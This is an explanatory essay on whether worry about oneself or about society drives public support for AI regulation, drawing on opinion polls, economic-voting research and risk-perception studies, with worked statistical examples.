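# Does worry about society or worry about oneself drive public support for AI regulation?

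## What personal and societal AI risk mean, and what counts as support for regulation

Regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) means the rules that governments set for companies that build AI systems and for the people and organisations that use them. Proposals range from labelling AI-generated images, to testing systems for safety before release, to halting development of the most powerful systems. In many countries, large majorities tell pollsters that they want AI regulated. To explain this support, researchers focus largely on two possible causes: people's worry about what AI will do to them personally, and their worry about what it will do to their country or to humanity.

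Whether support comes from worry about society or about oneself matters to lawmakers who want to prevent rare but very large AI harms, up to human extinction. They need a lasting mandate, meaning public backing that politicians believe authorises or obliges them to act. Nobody sees the disaster that such catastrophic-risk policy prevents, while its costs are visible from the start. A mandate is durable if it survives falling attention, rising costs, partisan conflict and a change of government. Whether it does may depend on the kind of worry behind it. People who support regulation because they fear for their own jobs could come to demand job protection and leave extinction aside. Support based on judgments about society can last even if supporters are never harmed themselves, but it may also have little effect on how they vote.

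In the March edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 70% of American adults expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities, 30% of employed adults were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete, and 74% of adults thought the government was doing too little to regulate it. These figures don't show that Americans want regulation for society's sake, even though far more of them saw a threat to jobs in general than to their own. The minority who fear for their own jobs might supply most of the pressure for rules. Others may want regulation for reasons unconnected with jobs, such as distrust of AI companies. And people who expect a worse labour market may want rules because it would eventually hurt them too.

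### Personal, group and societal concern

Personal (or egocentric) concern is worry about harm to oneself, such as losing one's job or being robbed by a scammer using a cloned voice. Societal concern is worry about harm to the country or humanity, such as mass unemployment or the loss of human control over AI. Political scientists call it "sociotropic", a term from the study of voting. Group concern lies between the two and is worry about harm to one's family, occupation, town or generation, such as a parent's worry that her children won't find work. In *Sociotropic Politics*, a study of how the economy affects Americans' votes, Kinder and Kiewiet (1981) compared only the personal and national levels, but they acknowledged a long-standing view that much of politics happens at the level of groups.

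People's worries seldom fit only one of these categories. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own; he pictures driverless trucks running day and night on the interstate. He is worried about himself, his occupation and the country at once. Survey questions can also combine the categories. Konduparty (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 53% of Americans worried that AI could put them or another member of their household out of work. Some of them presumably fear for their own job and others for a spouse's, so the figure mixes personal and group concern. The same difficulty arises with age. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), adults under 30 are the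 most likely to think that AI will be bad for society and also the most likely to think it will be bad for them. A 22-year-old who expects AI to make starting out hard for everyone her age could be expressing that one group concern in both answers.

The personal-societal gap is the difference between how much risk people see for others and how much they see for themselves. Measuring it properly requires two questions that differ only in whom they are about. The Quinnipiac job questions differ in other ways too. Quinnipiac asked all adults what they expected to happen to job opportunities, but asked only employed people how concerned they were about their own jobs. Job opportunities can also shrink without layoffs, if firms stop hiring. Part of the gap between 70% and 30% therefore comes from the questions themselves. Lockerbie (2006), in *Economics and Politics*, found the same flaw in older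 research on voting. Questions about the national economy mostly mentioned the government or the parties, while questions about personal finances did not, which gave the national answers an advantage in predicting votes. Hearn (2019), in *Disentangling the relationship between sociotropic and egotropic trade attitudes*, avoided this flaw by asking Japanese respondents otherwise identical questions about whether the growth of trade had made things better or worse "for you personally" and "for the Japanese in general".

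### Information and motive

The information on which people base an opinion is a separate matter from their reason for caring. A selfish voter can use national information, and an altruist can learn from personal experience. All four combinations are possible, and each could lead to the same demand for regulation:

| | Motive: self-interest | Motive: concern for others |
|---|---|---|
| **Information about oneself** | A call-centre worker whose employer is installing a chatbot wants rules that protect her job | A worker who has already lost his job to a chatbot wants to spare other people the experience |
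| **Information about the country** | An accountant reads that AI layoffs are rising and wants rules because she may be next | A pensioner with no job to lose reads the same news and wants rules for those still at work |

Research on voting has long confused sociotropic judgments, in which voters judge a government by the national economy, with concern for others. Kinder and Kiewiet allowed that such voters might be altruists or might be "totally self-interested", because national conditions are a better guide than their own finances to what a government will eventually do for their welfare. Prosser, Larner and Fernández-Roldán Díaz quote the passage in full in *Self-interest, Sociotropy and Social Policy*. Kiewiet and Lewis-Beck likewise warn in *No Man is an Island* that a voter may promote the public interest as an indirect route to his or her own. Lockerbie names five publications that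 nevertheless equated sociotropic judgments with concern for others.

He also reproduces the political scientist Robert Lane's list of ways that national news can matter to a self-interested person, some of which apply well to AI. When many others lose their jobs, one's own job prospects worsen. Some goods are available to one person only if everyone has them. Lane gives the examples of peace and low inflation. Protection from an AI system that has escaped human control is another such good, since no household can buy it for itself.

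Schaffer and Spilker (2019), in *Self-interest versus sociotropic considerations*, a study of opinion on free trade, distinguish "true" sociotropic preferences from "obfuscated" egocentric ones. The first come from caring about others. The second look the same in a survey but rest on self-interest, for instance because people who cannot tell how a policy will affect them fall back on what they know about the country. In their view, ordinary survey data can separate the two only where a person's own situation clearly differs from the nation's. With AI, an example would be an electrician who earns well from building data centres but believes that AI will hurt most other workers. If she still wants strict regulation, self-interest is a poor explanation.

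Hearn's experiment offers some evidence that people use their view of how something affects the country to judge how it affects them. He surveyed 1,000 people in Japan in 2017 and randomly varied which of two questions came first. Respondents who were first asked how trade affects the Japanese in general gave different answers about how it affects them personally (p = 0.01), mainly because thinking about the nation reduced their uncertainty. Asking the personal question first had no detectable effect on answers about the nation. This is one study on trade, with a very mild intervention. But AI is similar in that most people can only guess what it will do to them, and they hear a great deal about what it will do to everyone. A worker's fear for her own job may therefore have come from news about the national economy.

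For these reasons the term societal concern describes what a worry is about and leaves open why the person has it.

### Why extinction is both a personal and a societal risk

The distinction between risk to oneself and risk to society is clear in principle for unemployment, because AI can take other people's jobs without taking the respondent's. Human extinction would include the respondent, so the two risks can't be separated in the same way.

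The economist Charles Jones (2025) treats extinction as a purely personal risk in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* He starts from the roughly $10 million at which American policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person (0.01 × $10 million), which is more than a year's economic output per head. By comparison, he estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of its output during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of around 0.3%. The $100,000 figure counts only the value to people who are now alive, and each of them could endorse it out of self-interest alone.

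Shulman and Thornley reach a related conclusion about governments in *Longtermism's Limited Role*. They argue that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without relying on longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. They add that the longtermist argument would justify reducing the risk even if it required extreme sacrifices from the present generation, and that a democratic government cannot adopt such a policy.

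A person who worries about extinction may have in mind their own death, the deaths of everyone else alive, the loss of all future generations, or some blend of these. Surveys usually record a single answer. In the September edition of Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, a figure that combines these worries in unknown proportions. The blend probably varies with age and with beliefs about timing. An 80-year-old who expects the danger in fifty years has almost no personal stake in it, while a 20-year-old who expects it in ten has a very large one. Many people may also accept that humanity is at risk without picturing their own death, and for them the worry will work much like concern about a distant public problem. Extinction worry counts as societal concern because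 it is about humanity as a whole, but a finding that it raises support for regulation would not show that the support is unselfish.

### Exposure and felt worry

Exposure is how likely AI is to actually affect a person, while personal concern is how worried that person feels. Someone can be highly exposed but not very worried, or worried but not very exposed, so studies that use one to measure the other can reach wrong conclusions.

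Some figures suggest a modest link between contact with AI and perceived risk. Fortune (2026) reported a poll in which 18% of American workers thought it at least somewhat likely that new technology, automation, robots or AI would eliminate their job within five years. The share was 23% among those whose employer had adopted AI. British polling covered by the Oxford Internet Institute found the opposite pattern, with 56% of people who had never used AI seeing it as a risk to society, against 26% of weekly users. The two results are compatible because workers in the American poll judged the threat to their own job, while people in the British one judged the threat to society. Using a tool by choice also differs from having an employer install it. The British pattern doesn't prove that familiarity reduces worry, since people who distrust AI may avoid it.

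In *New Technology, New Employment Threat?*, Grant, Green and Evans use surveys in Britain and the United States to compare how support for AI regulation is influenced by exposure to AI at work and by concern about the national economy, the labour market and democracy. Even if exposure turned out to have no connection with support for regulation, personal concern could still have one, because many exposed workers are not worried and some unexposed ones are.

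### Support for regulation and salience

Support for regulation is a stated preference for rules on AI, and it varies widely in strength. The survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one of the most general measures, asking respondents to rate on a seven-point scale how far they agreed that AI "requires regulation". Agreeing does not commit respondents to any particular rule, so someone who wants labels on deepfakes and someone who wants a ban on advanced systems can both choose the highest point. The survey also asked whether AI is an opportunity or a risk, but only for "human society". A study limited to such items could find a link between societal concern and support for regulation, but it could not test whether personal concern is also linked to support.

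More specific questions show that support varies by measure. In Quinnipiac's September survey, 91% of Americans thought it important that the country establish guardrails for AI, and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. Support was lower partly because of the question's format, since respondents had to pick one of four options on the pace of development but could approve of standards without choosing between alternatives. Still, an explanation of why people approve of guardrails may not explain support for a halt, and catastrophic-risk policy includes such demanding measures.

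Salience is how much an issue weighs with people when they vote or act. A high importance rating in a poll doesn't necessarily show it. In the AP-NORC poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, about eight in ten American adults called it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control. About as many wanted the government to protect the workforce, and most also rated limiting environmental harm and growing the economy as highly important. Respondents could rate all of these aims highly, but in an election they have to prioritize, and a voter who sincerely wants AI under human control may still choose a candidate based on grocery prices.

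### What a causal claim requires

The claim that societal concern drives support for regulation is causal. It means that people's support would change if they became more worried about society while their worry about themselves stayed the same. The claim that personal concern drives support means that more worry about themselves would change their support even if their worry about society stayed the same. Both claims can be true, and the remaining question is then which effect is larger. Three types of study are relevant to these claims.

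A poll asks a sample of people the same questions and reports how many gave each answer. If the sample is random, the results also describe the whole population within a known margin of error. For its March survey, Quinnipiac called randomly generated telephone numbers until it had reached 1,397 adults, which gives a margin of 3.3 percentage points either way. Polls are good at showing how common an opinion is and how it changes, but they cannot show what causes it. Between April 2025 and March 2026, Quinnipiac found increases in the share of people who expected fewer jobs, the share of workers who feared losing their own, and the share of people who wanted more regulation. Any of these changes could have influenced the others, or the news could have caused all three.

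A regression is a statistical calculation that estimates how one answer varies with another among people who are alike in other measured respects. In its simplest form:

support = a + b₁ × personal concern + b₂ × societal concern + other traits + error

Here b₂ is the average difference in support between two people who are one step apart in societal concern but have the same personal concern and the same other traits. It may not equal the causal effect of societal concern, for three reasons. First, Fordham and Kleinberg (2012), in *How Can Economic Interests Influence Support for Free Trade?*, object that using one attitude to predict another leaves the direction of causation open. People who already favour regulation may describe the risks as worse to justify it. Second, something outside the equation, such as political ideology, may shape both worry and support. NatCen, a British social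 research institute, cites early research in which ideology mattered more for support than self-interest or perceived benefits to society, and American evidence that conservatives tend to see AI as risky and yet oppose regulatory oversight. Third, one worry may produce the other, as Hearn's results suggest. If national news makes a man afraid for his own job, and the fear makes him want rules, b₂ leaves out this part of the news's effect because the equation holds his personal concern fixed.

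In a randomised survey experiment, researchers randomly assign respondents to different versions of a questionnaire. One group might read that AI threatens their occupation while another reads nothing. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that, because the groups were formed by chance, differences in their answers reflect the version they received, plus random noise. This makes the direction of causation clear, but the text may have affected more than the worry the researchers meant to change.

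Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) treat this as a general problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. In their example, half the respondents read that a foreign country is a democracy. Those respondents also become more likely to assume that the country is in Europe, so any difference in their answers may come from the assumed location. Information equivalence requires respondents' beliefs about everything else to be the same whichever version they read. Texts about AI will often violate this condition. Someone who reads that AI will destroy millions of jobs has good reason to worry more about her own, and someone who learns that her occupation is at risk may well conclude that the country is in trouble. Researchers can state the other facts outright, for instance by telling respondents that their own jobs are safe, but Dafoe and colleagues found that this controls only the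 beliefs that the text mentions and those closely tied to them. They also recommend checking afterwards whether other beliefs have shifted.

Two cautions from the EGAP guide apply especially to AI. Respondents who have often seen a warning in the news may not react to reading it again, so a weak effect does not prove that the warning never mattered. Effects found in a survey may also not hold outside it. The guide cites research on corruption in which the same kind of information affected support for incumbents very differently in a survey and in the field.

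## What studies of economic voting found about personal and national concerns

Voters tend to punish governments for bad economic times. In 1971 the political scientist Gerald Kramer reported that between 1896 and 1964 the party in power in the United States won a larger share of the congressional vote when real incomes had risen. Nobody disputes this, according to Linn, Nagler and Morales (2010), in *Economics, Elections, and Voting Behavior*, but political scientists have argued for decades about whether people vote on their own finances or on how the country is doing. Election totals can't separate the two explanations, because in a boom most households gain while the country prospers. Support for AI regulation raises the same difficulty, since Americans' fears for their own jobs and for jobs in general have grown together.

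### Kinder and Kiewiet's surveys

Kinder and Kiewiet (1979), in *Economic Discontent and Political Behavior*, used surveys of individual voters in the congressional elections of 1956 to 1976. They measured personal grievance by whether people were unhappy with recent changes in their finances and whether unemployment had recently affected them. Their measures of national judgment were people's views of recent business conditions and of which party would manage national economic problems better. Voters with personal grievances showed little inclination to punish candidates of the president's party. National judgments did predict votes, and opinions about the parties' competence predicted them more strongly than opinions about business conditions. Kinder and Kiewiet traced national judgments to party loyalty and people's reading of national economic conditions, rather than to generalising from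 personal troubles.

In *Sociotropic Politics*, Kinder and Kiewiet checked whether they had missed an effect of personal hardship. The way survey staff classified people's complaints could have hidden one. In 1976, only about half of the answers filed under employment concerned unemployment, and the rest included complaints about long hours and, from sales clerks, about the public. Kinder and Kiewiet recoded the interviews to separate these. Hardship might also have made people change party. Researchers usually compare voters with the same party loyalty, which would hide such an effect, so Kinder and Kiewiet also examined changes in loyalty.

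They then followed the same people from one election to the next. Those whose experience of unemployment had worsened between 1972 and 1974 were somewhat more inclined to switch to the Democrats, who were then in opposition, but otherwise they found only traces of an effect. In presidential elections, unemployment seemed to reduce the governing party's vote, but once they took account of age, race, sex and social status, the effect remained in 1972 and disappeared in 1976. Personal economic discontent also reduced turnout slightly and erratically, so some of the people with the strongest grievances were less likely to vote. According to Linn and colleagues, a 1983 study of presidential elections by Kiewiet similarly found that national evaluations generally had a statistically significant relationship with the vote and personal ones generally did not.

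The question wording that Lockerbie criticised explains some of this. He notes that the question about business conditions, which mentions neither party nor government, was among the weakest predictors in the 1981 study.

### Kramer's objection

A decade after his study of election totals, Kramer (1981) argued in *The Ecological Fallacy Revisited* that a survey at a single election could not reliably detect self-interested voting even if every voter practised it. The ecological fallacy is the error of drawing conclusions about individuals from data on groups, but Kramer argued that in this case the group data were the better guide to individuals.

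His argument begins with the reasons why a person's income changes. Government policy causes part of the change, for example through a tax cut or a badly managed recession. The rest has private causes, such as a promotion, retirement or an inheritance. A self-interested voter has reason to reward or punish the government only for the part it caused. In its simplest form, with votes treated as a degree of support, the model has two equations:

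support for the government = party leaning + β × government-caused income change

observed income change = government-caused change + private change

Here β (beta) is the number of points of support the government gains for each percentage point it adds to a voter's income. Researchers want to know β, but they can observe only the total change in income, not how much of it the government caused.

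Suppose that policy changes everyone's income by the same percentage. Within one election, voters' income changes then differ only for private reasons, and no voter blames the government for those differences. Comparing people whose incomes rose with people whose incomes fell therefore gives no information about β. The effect of policy can be seen only by comparing elections.

In an invented example, five voters are purely self-interested and β is 2. The government costs every voter 3% of their income in a recession and adds 3% in a later upswing. Support is measured from 0 to 100, and income changes are in percent.

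| Voter | Party leaning | Recession: private change | Recession: observed change | Recession: support | Upswing: private change | Upswing: observed change | Upswing: support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | −8 | −11 | 24 | −4 | −1 | 36 |
| B | 70 | −4 | −7 | 64 | 0 | +3 | 76 |
| C | 60 | 0 | −3 | 54 | −8 | −5 | 66 |
| D | 50 | +4 | +1 | 44 | +8 | +11 | 56 |
| E | 40 | +8 | +5 | 34 | +4 | +7 | 46 |
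| **Average** | 50 | 0 | −3 | 44 | 0 | +3 | 56 |

Voter A, for instance, starts from a leaning of 30 and loses 6 points of support in the recession (2 × −3), which leaves 24. A researcher who surveys these five people in the recession and fits a straight line to income change and support gets a slope of exactly zero. In the upswing the slope is −0.25, which would suggest that people slightly punish a government when their incomes rise. The researcher would conclude from either survey alone that personal finances don't matter. Between the two elections, however, average income change rises by 6 points and average support by 12, so the slope is 2, the true β.

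Comparing elections is less exact in practice because some events outside the government's control, such as an oil shock, affect nearly everyone. Kramer calculated that if such events cause half of the variation in average income changes, the estimate will be half the true β. If the government also offsets a quarter of each outside shock, and its other policies vary as much as the shocks do, the estimate rises to about three quarters of the true β (19/25). In both cases the estimate has the right sign but is too small.

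Real policies don't affect everyone equally, so a comparison within one election does pick up something. If the government-caused and private changes are unrelated, Kramer's formula becomes:

within-election slope = β × (government-caused share of the variance in income changes) + bias

Any accidental correlation between party leaning and income change creates this bias. In one illustration, Kramer assumed that β is 0.5 and that policy causes 10% of the variance. The slope is then 0.05 + 5r, where r is that correlation. An r of only 0.05 makes the bias 0.25, five times as large as the part that reflects real behaviour. The sign of r can also change, because upturns tend to favour people on low incomes, who were more likely to be Democrats. It will therefore tend to be positive in a boom under a Democratic president and negative in one under a Republican. Kramer expected surveys to find weak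 effects that varied from one election to the next, which is what they had found.

He also objected to the evidence on national judgments. All voters in an election live in the same national economy, so if they disagree about how it is doing, they must perceive it differently, and people tend to see the economy in a way that suits their party. Suppose the five voters rate the national economy from 1 to 5 and party leaning alone determines the rating, so that A gives it 1, E 2, D 3, C 4 and B 5. In both elections, each extra point on the rating then goes with exactly 10 more points of support for the government. A researcher would see strong sociotropic voting, even though these voters care only about their own incomes.

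Putting both measures into one regression doesn't solve the problem. Kramer noted that in Kinder and Kiewiet's results, the partial correlations between national judgments and personal circumstances ranged from zero to 0.13, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. Because the two measures overlap so little, each one's coefficient stays close to what it would be in a separate regression. Kramer thought concern for others probably has some influence on voters, but that the existing evidence could not show how much. Comparisons between elections can't show this either, because they measure the combined effect of personal and national concerns.

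### The same trap in research on AI

Kramer's argument applies most directly to studies that use a person's exposure to AI to explain support for regulation. Suppose better AI systems raise every worker's chance of losing their job by ten percentage points, and all of them respond by wanting stricter rules. A survey taken afterward would still find that some people have riskier jobs than others, for instance because their employer is failing or they are on a temporary contract. Those differences have nothing to do with AI, so they may be unrelated to support for regulating it. A researcher could then report that job risk has no effect on support, even though the added risk from AI had made every worker more supportive.

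In practice AI will affect translators and plumbers differently, so researchers can compare occupations. Kramer's formula suggests that if AI accounts for a quarter of the variance in workers' job risk, and everything else is unrelated to support, the estimated slope will be a quarter of the true effect. Measuring only the risk from AI reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because comparing occupations still leaves out any effect AI has on all of them at once. The risk of human extinction is the extreme case, because at any one time it is largely the same for everybody, apart from differences in how long people expect to live. Differences in exposure to it can therefore explain almost none of the differences in support.

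The objection is weaker for studies of worry. Kramer wanted to know how real economic outcomes affect votes, and he set aside perceptions except where they reflected those outcomes. For AI regulation, perceptions are part of what researchers want to explain. Two people who face the same extinction risk may worry about it to different degrees, and the more worried one may want stricter rules for that reason, even if the worry is mistaken. Comparing people at one date can detect this, though Kramer's point about party loyalty still applies.

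Comparisons over time have the opposite weakness. Job fears and demand for regulation rose together in Quinnipiac's surveys, but this could reflect either personal or societal concern. The sort of calculation Kramer had in mind needs many elections, and two surveys a year apart are far too few for it.

Kramer suggested studying groups whose interests conflict with the nation's. His example was free trade. If trade benefits the country but some car and steel workers lose their jobs because of it, these workers' votes should show whether they put the country first. A comparable test for AI would look at workers who believe AI is good for the country but whose occupation it is shrinking. Kramer thought it would be exceedingly difficult to devise a test that separates the two motives, because a car worker who votes for protection may be thinking of his fellow workers, and almost any self-interested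 voter can find others who share his interest. Concern about how AI affects one's own group is hard to classify for the same reason.

### Evidence that people do vote on their own finances

Later researchers found more pocketbook voting when they measured personal circumstances better. Lockerbie used the 1992 American National Election Study, which asked respondents whether the federal government's economic policies had made their family better or worse off, then asked the same about the nation's economy. The personal question partly meets Kramer's objection because respondents themselves separate the government's effects on their finances from other causes. The two answers were related but distinct, with a correlation of 0.31.

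The personal and national answers both predicted votes. Lockerbie reports standardised coefficients, which give the number of standard deviations the outcome moves when an answer moves by one. For the presidential vote, the coefficient was 0.24 for the personal answer and 0.23 for the national one. For House votes, the coefficients were 0.14 and 0.21, and for approval of President Bush, 0.21 and 0.25. These equations did not hold party loyalty fixed, which could have inflated both coefficients, because a loyal Republican in 1992 had a reason to answer both questions favourably and to vote for Bush.

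Healy, Persson and Snowberg (2017), in *Digging into the Pocketbook*, matched the tax records of Swedish households to interviews with the same people about the 2010 election. With survey answers alone, they reproduced the usual finding that judgments of the national economy mattered much more to the vote than judgments of personal finances. They then predicted each person's answer about their finances from the actual change in their household's income, and used only the predicted part to explain the vote. Measured this way, personal finances mattered at least as much as national judgments. They attribute the difference to people answering questions about their finances imprecisely, since random error in a measure shrinks its estimated effect.

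Healy and colleagues' findings about timing also fit Kramer's model. The centre-right coalition that governed Sweden from 2006 cut taxes on earnings in its first year, which mainly benefited low and middle earners. Changes in household income in that year predicted votes for the coalition better than changes in later years, when the financial crisis reduced incomes. Voters apparently gave the government credit for what it had done and did not blame it for a worldwide recession. Because the tax cut benefited people with jobs but not pensioners or the unemployed, some other difference between these groups might have influenced the result. But the result held when they excluded pensioners and households whose membership had changed, and it persisted in a somewhat weaker form when they accounted for how people had voted in 2006.

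Programmes that pay some households and not others offer a cleaner comparison, because the government clearly caused the difference between them. Healy and colleagues cite three studies of individual-level data, from Uruguay, Romania and Russia, that all found significant pocketbook voting. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (2011), by Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, examined a Uruguayan anti-poverty programme that gave cash to households below a cut-off on an eligibility score. Households just below the cut-off were much like those just above it, apart from the money. Households that received the money were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the current government over the previous one. Such studies show that personal gains can change political support, but they can't show whether national concerns matter more, because everyone in the comparison lives in the same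 country at the same time.

Research on layoffs comes closer to the test Kramer proposed. *Costly Jobs* (Margalit, 2011) found that local votes for incumbent American presidents fell more when foreign competition had destroyed jobs than when other causes had. The loss of votes was smaller where the government had certified more of the affected workers for retraining and income support. Local results cannot show whether the laid-off workers or their neighbours changed their votes. Still, the finding suggests that the political effect of an AI layoff may depend on whether people blame a cause the government could have controlled.

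Researchers have tried to answer Kramer's charge that national judgments merely express party loyalty by interviewing the same people more than once, since a lifelong loyalty can't explain why someone changes their mind. In *Retrospective Economic Judgments Predict Individual-Level Changes in Vote Preference in the US*, Bai and Federico report two American studies of this kind, in which people's views of the recent national economy predicted later changes in their vote preference. Linn and colleagues describe an earlier study by Michael Lewis-Beck, who interviewed Americans in January and July 1984 and accounted for their earlier party loyalty. He found that both personal and national evaluations influenced how people rated the government's economic performance, which in turn influenced their vote.

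The Swedish tax records show that party loyalty still distorts people's views of the national economy more than their views of their own finances. Among people with the same actual income changes, supporters of the governing coalition described their own finances more favourably than its opponents did. The partisan gap was about twice as large for views of the national economy. People who knew more about politics had a more positive view of the national economy, whatever their party, which suggests that these views also contain real information. Healy and colleagues speculate that voters use the national economy partly to learn how people like themselves are doing.

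### Self-interest and opinions about policy

Votes are an indirect guide to opinions about AI regulation, because candidates differ in many ways at once. Research on attitudes to particular policies is more relevant, and it also usually finds that self-interest explains little. The notes to *Sociotropic Politics* list studies of school desegregation, the Vietnam War and the energy crisis in which people's personal concerns had negligible political consequences. Sears and Funk reviewed many such studies in *The Limited Effect of Economic Self-Interest on the Political Attitudes of the Mass Public* (1990). They defined self-interest narrowly, as a policy's fairly immediate effect on the material well-being of a person or that person's family, and found that it generally predicted opinions weakly. Party loyalty, ideology and other long-standing values were better predictors.

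The exceptions are cases in which the stakes are large, clear and certain. Smokers are much more likely than nonsmokers to oppose higher tobacco taxes. Homeowners were more likely than tenants to support California's campaign to limit property taxes in the late 1970s. In both cases, people could see roughly how much money was at stake and had little doubt about who would pay. People deciding what to think about the Vietnam War could not make such a calculation unless a family member was likely to be sent there.

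Most proposals for regulating AI resemble the war more than the tobacco tax, because their effects on any one person are unclear. An accountant may believe that AI threatens her job, but she can't easily tell whether a rule that companies must test powerful systems before release would protect it. Even strong personal concern may therefore have little influence on her opinion of testing. A truck driver, however, can be fairly sure that a law requiring a human driver in every truck would help him keep his job. If the pattern that Sears and Funk describe extends to AI, personal concern will predict support for job protection better than support for catastrophic-risk policy. Personal concern may also become more important as layoffs make the threat more definite, which would mostly increase demand for rules that protect particular jobs.

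Trade is a useful comparison because, like AI, it could bring overall gains at the expense of certain workers. Mansfield and Mutz (2009), in *Support for Free Trade*, used two representative surveys of Americans to test whether people's skills or industry explained their views on trade, as economic models based on income predict. They found little support for either explanation. Better-educated people favoured trade more, but this seemed to be because they were less anxious about foreigners and other out-groups, not because they expected higher pay. People's beliefs about how trade affected the American economy predicted their opinions on trade better than their own material interests did.

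Kramer's objection does not easily explain the weak results for personal interest in that study, because exposure to foreign competition varies widely between industries. The strong results for national beliefs are more doubtful, because they are open to Fordham and Kleinberg's objection about the direction of causation. Margalit's findings are compatible with those of Mansfield and Mutz, because Margalit studied places where people had already lost their jobs, whereas working in an industry that faces foreign competition means only that a person might lose theirs.

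## What risk research found about who asks for protection

Studies of voting and trade mostly deal with gains and losses people have already felt. Much of the harm people fear from AI has not happened yet, so they have to estimate how likely it is, how bad it would be and whom it would affect. Psychologists began studying such estimates in the 1970s, largely because of the controversy over nuclear power. Some of their results are consistent with Kinder and Kiewiet's finding that judgments about the country matter more than personal circumstances. But they also identified a class of hazards for which worry about oneself seems to matter more.

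### Why people see more risk for others than for themselves

Psychologists asked 258 college students to compare their chances of experiencing 42 future events with their classmates'. On average, the students thought they were more likely than their classmates to experience the good events and less likely to experience the bad ones. Psychologists call this unrealistic optimism, or the optimistic bias. Another 100 students made the same comparison for 45 threats to health and life, and they showed the bias for 34. The bias was stronger for problems they thought they could control and for problems they had never had.

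Klein and Helweg-Larsen (2002), in *Perceived Control and the Optimistic Bias*, combined 27 samples and found that the more control people thought they had over an event, the larger their optimistic bias was. The strength of this link varied with nationality, whether the participants were students and how researchers measured the bias. Helweg-Larsen and Shepperd, in *Do Moderators of the Optimistic Bias Affect Personal or Target Risk Estimates?*, reviewed whether factors that influence the bias change people's estimates of their own risk or of other people's. Perceived control, previous experience and anxiety appeared to affect mainly people's estimates of their own risk.

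An accountant who is sure she could retrain may rate her own job as safe without being more optimistic about other accountants. If she watches a colleague lose his job to an AI system, she may see more risk for herself while her view of the risk to the country stays the same. The gap between personal and societal concern about AI could close this way without any change in societal concern.

*Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (2011) shows that a gap can appear for purely statistical reasons even when people's answers are unbiased, so a gap doesn't prove that people are deceiving themselves. Suppose AI gives nine workers in ten a 2% chance of losing their job and the tenth a 42% chance. The average risk is 6%, so if all ten know their own odds, nine will correctly answer that they face less risk than average.

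News coverage may widen the gap. According to the impersonal impact hypothesis, the media change people's judgments about how common or serious a problem is in society, but not about their own risk. Three early studies supported this. *Impersonal Influence*, a book on how people's perceptions of large groups affect their politics, reports consistent evidence that the media shape those perceptions. It also considers party loyalty, personal experience and conversation as sources. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg (2000), in *Factors in Risk Perception*, was less convinced that the media matter, and thought research had not clearly linked their content to risk perception.

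News about AI could make people's fears for themselves affect their political views more, even if it leaves the fears unchanged. Mutz (1994), in *Contextualizing Personal Experience*, found that exposure to unemployment news appeared to make people's own experiences more influential in how they rated the president. Heavy coverage also made people more likely to generalise from their own experience to the state of the country. Mutz suggests that people tend to treat their troubles as isolated events, and that the news can help them see those troubles as a public matter. For example, a copywriter who loses work to a chatbot may put it down to bad luck unless she hears of thousands of similar cases and starts to blame the government.

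### Dread, the unknown and individual differences

The best-known explanation of why some hazards frighten people more than others is the psychometric model, which the American psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Paul Slovic began developing with colleagues in 1978. Its two main dimensions are dread and the unknown. Hazards that seem catastrophic, deadly and hard to control score high on dread. Hazards that are new and poorly understood score high on the unknown dimension, which Sjöberg calls novelty. Nuclear power scored high on both. In Slovic's work, the more people dreaded a hazard, the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it.

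AI is new, hard even for its developers to understand, and the subject of warnings about human extinction, so the model would predict strong public demand for regulation. But Sjöberg objects that the model explains much less than its supporters claimed. He points out in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (2002) that they averaged many people's ratings of each hazard before testing how well dread and novelty predicted perceived risk. The two dimensions seemed to explain 60% or more of the variance in the averaged ratings, but they explain about 20% in individual ratings. They explain even less of the variance in people's demand for risk reduction, perhaps about 15%, according to Sjöberg's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (1996).

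An invented example shows why averaging has such a large effect. Suppose differences in dread account for 1 unit of the variance in risk ratings and unrelated differences between people account for 4, so dread explains 20% of the variance (1/5). If a researcher averages six people's ratings of each hazard, the unrelated differences partly cancel out. Their variance falls to 0.67 units (4/6), and dread explains 60% of the total (1/1.67). With 100 people, dread explains 96% (1/1.04), although individuals are no easier to predict. The calculation assumes that the unrelated differences are independent of one another.

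Averages suited Kramer's purpose, and they may show why the public wants stricter rules for nuclear power than for bicycles. But averaging removes the differences between people, so it can't show why one person wants stricter rules on AI than her neighbour does.

Sjöberg also thinks that dread probably results from seeing a high risk, rather than causing people to see one, as the model holds. He thinks that novelty matters little and that the sense that a technology interferes with nature matters more. Trust in experts and authorities, another popular explanation, typically accounts for only about 10% of the variance. Sjöberg estimated that his own model, which uses a person's attitude to the technology, a specific fear and a general sensitivity to risk, explains 30–40% or more. For nuclear waste, he measured the specific fear by asking about natural background radiation, and general sensitivity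 by averaging people's ratings of risks unrelated to radiation.

This model fits better partly because people's attitudes to nuclear power are close to a judgment of how dangerous nuclear waste is. General sensitivity, the tendency to worry about risks of all kinds, is the more useful idea for AI. People with high general sensitivity will tend to report high personal and societal concern about AI, and they may want more regulation of everything. In a survey that asks only about AI, some of the support that comes from this general tendency would appear to come from worries about AI.

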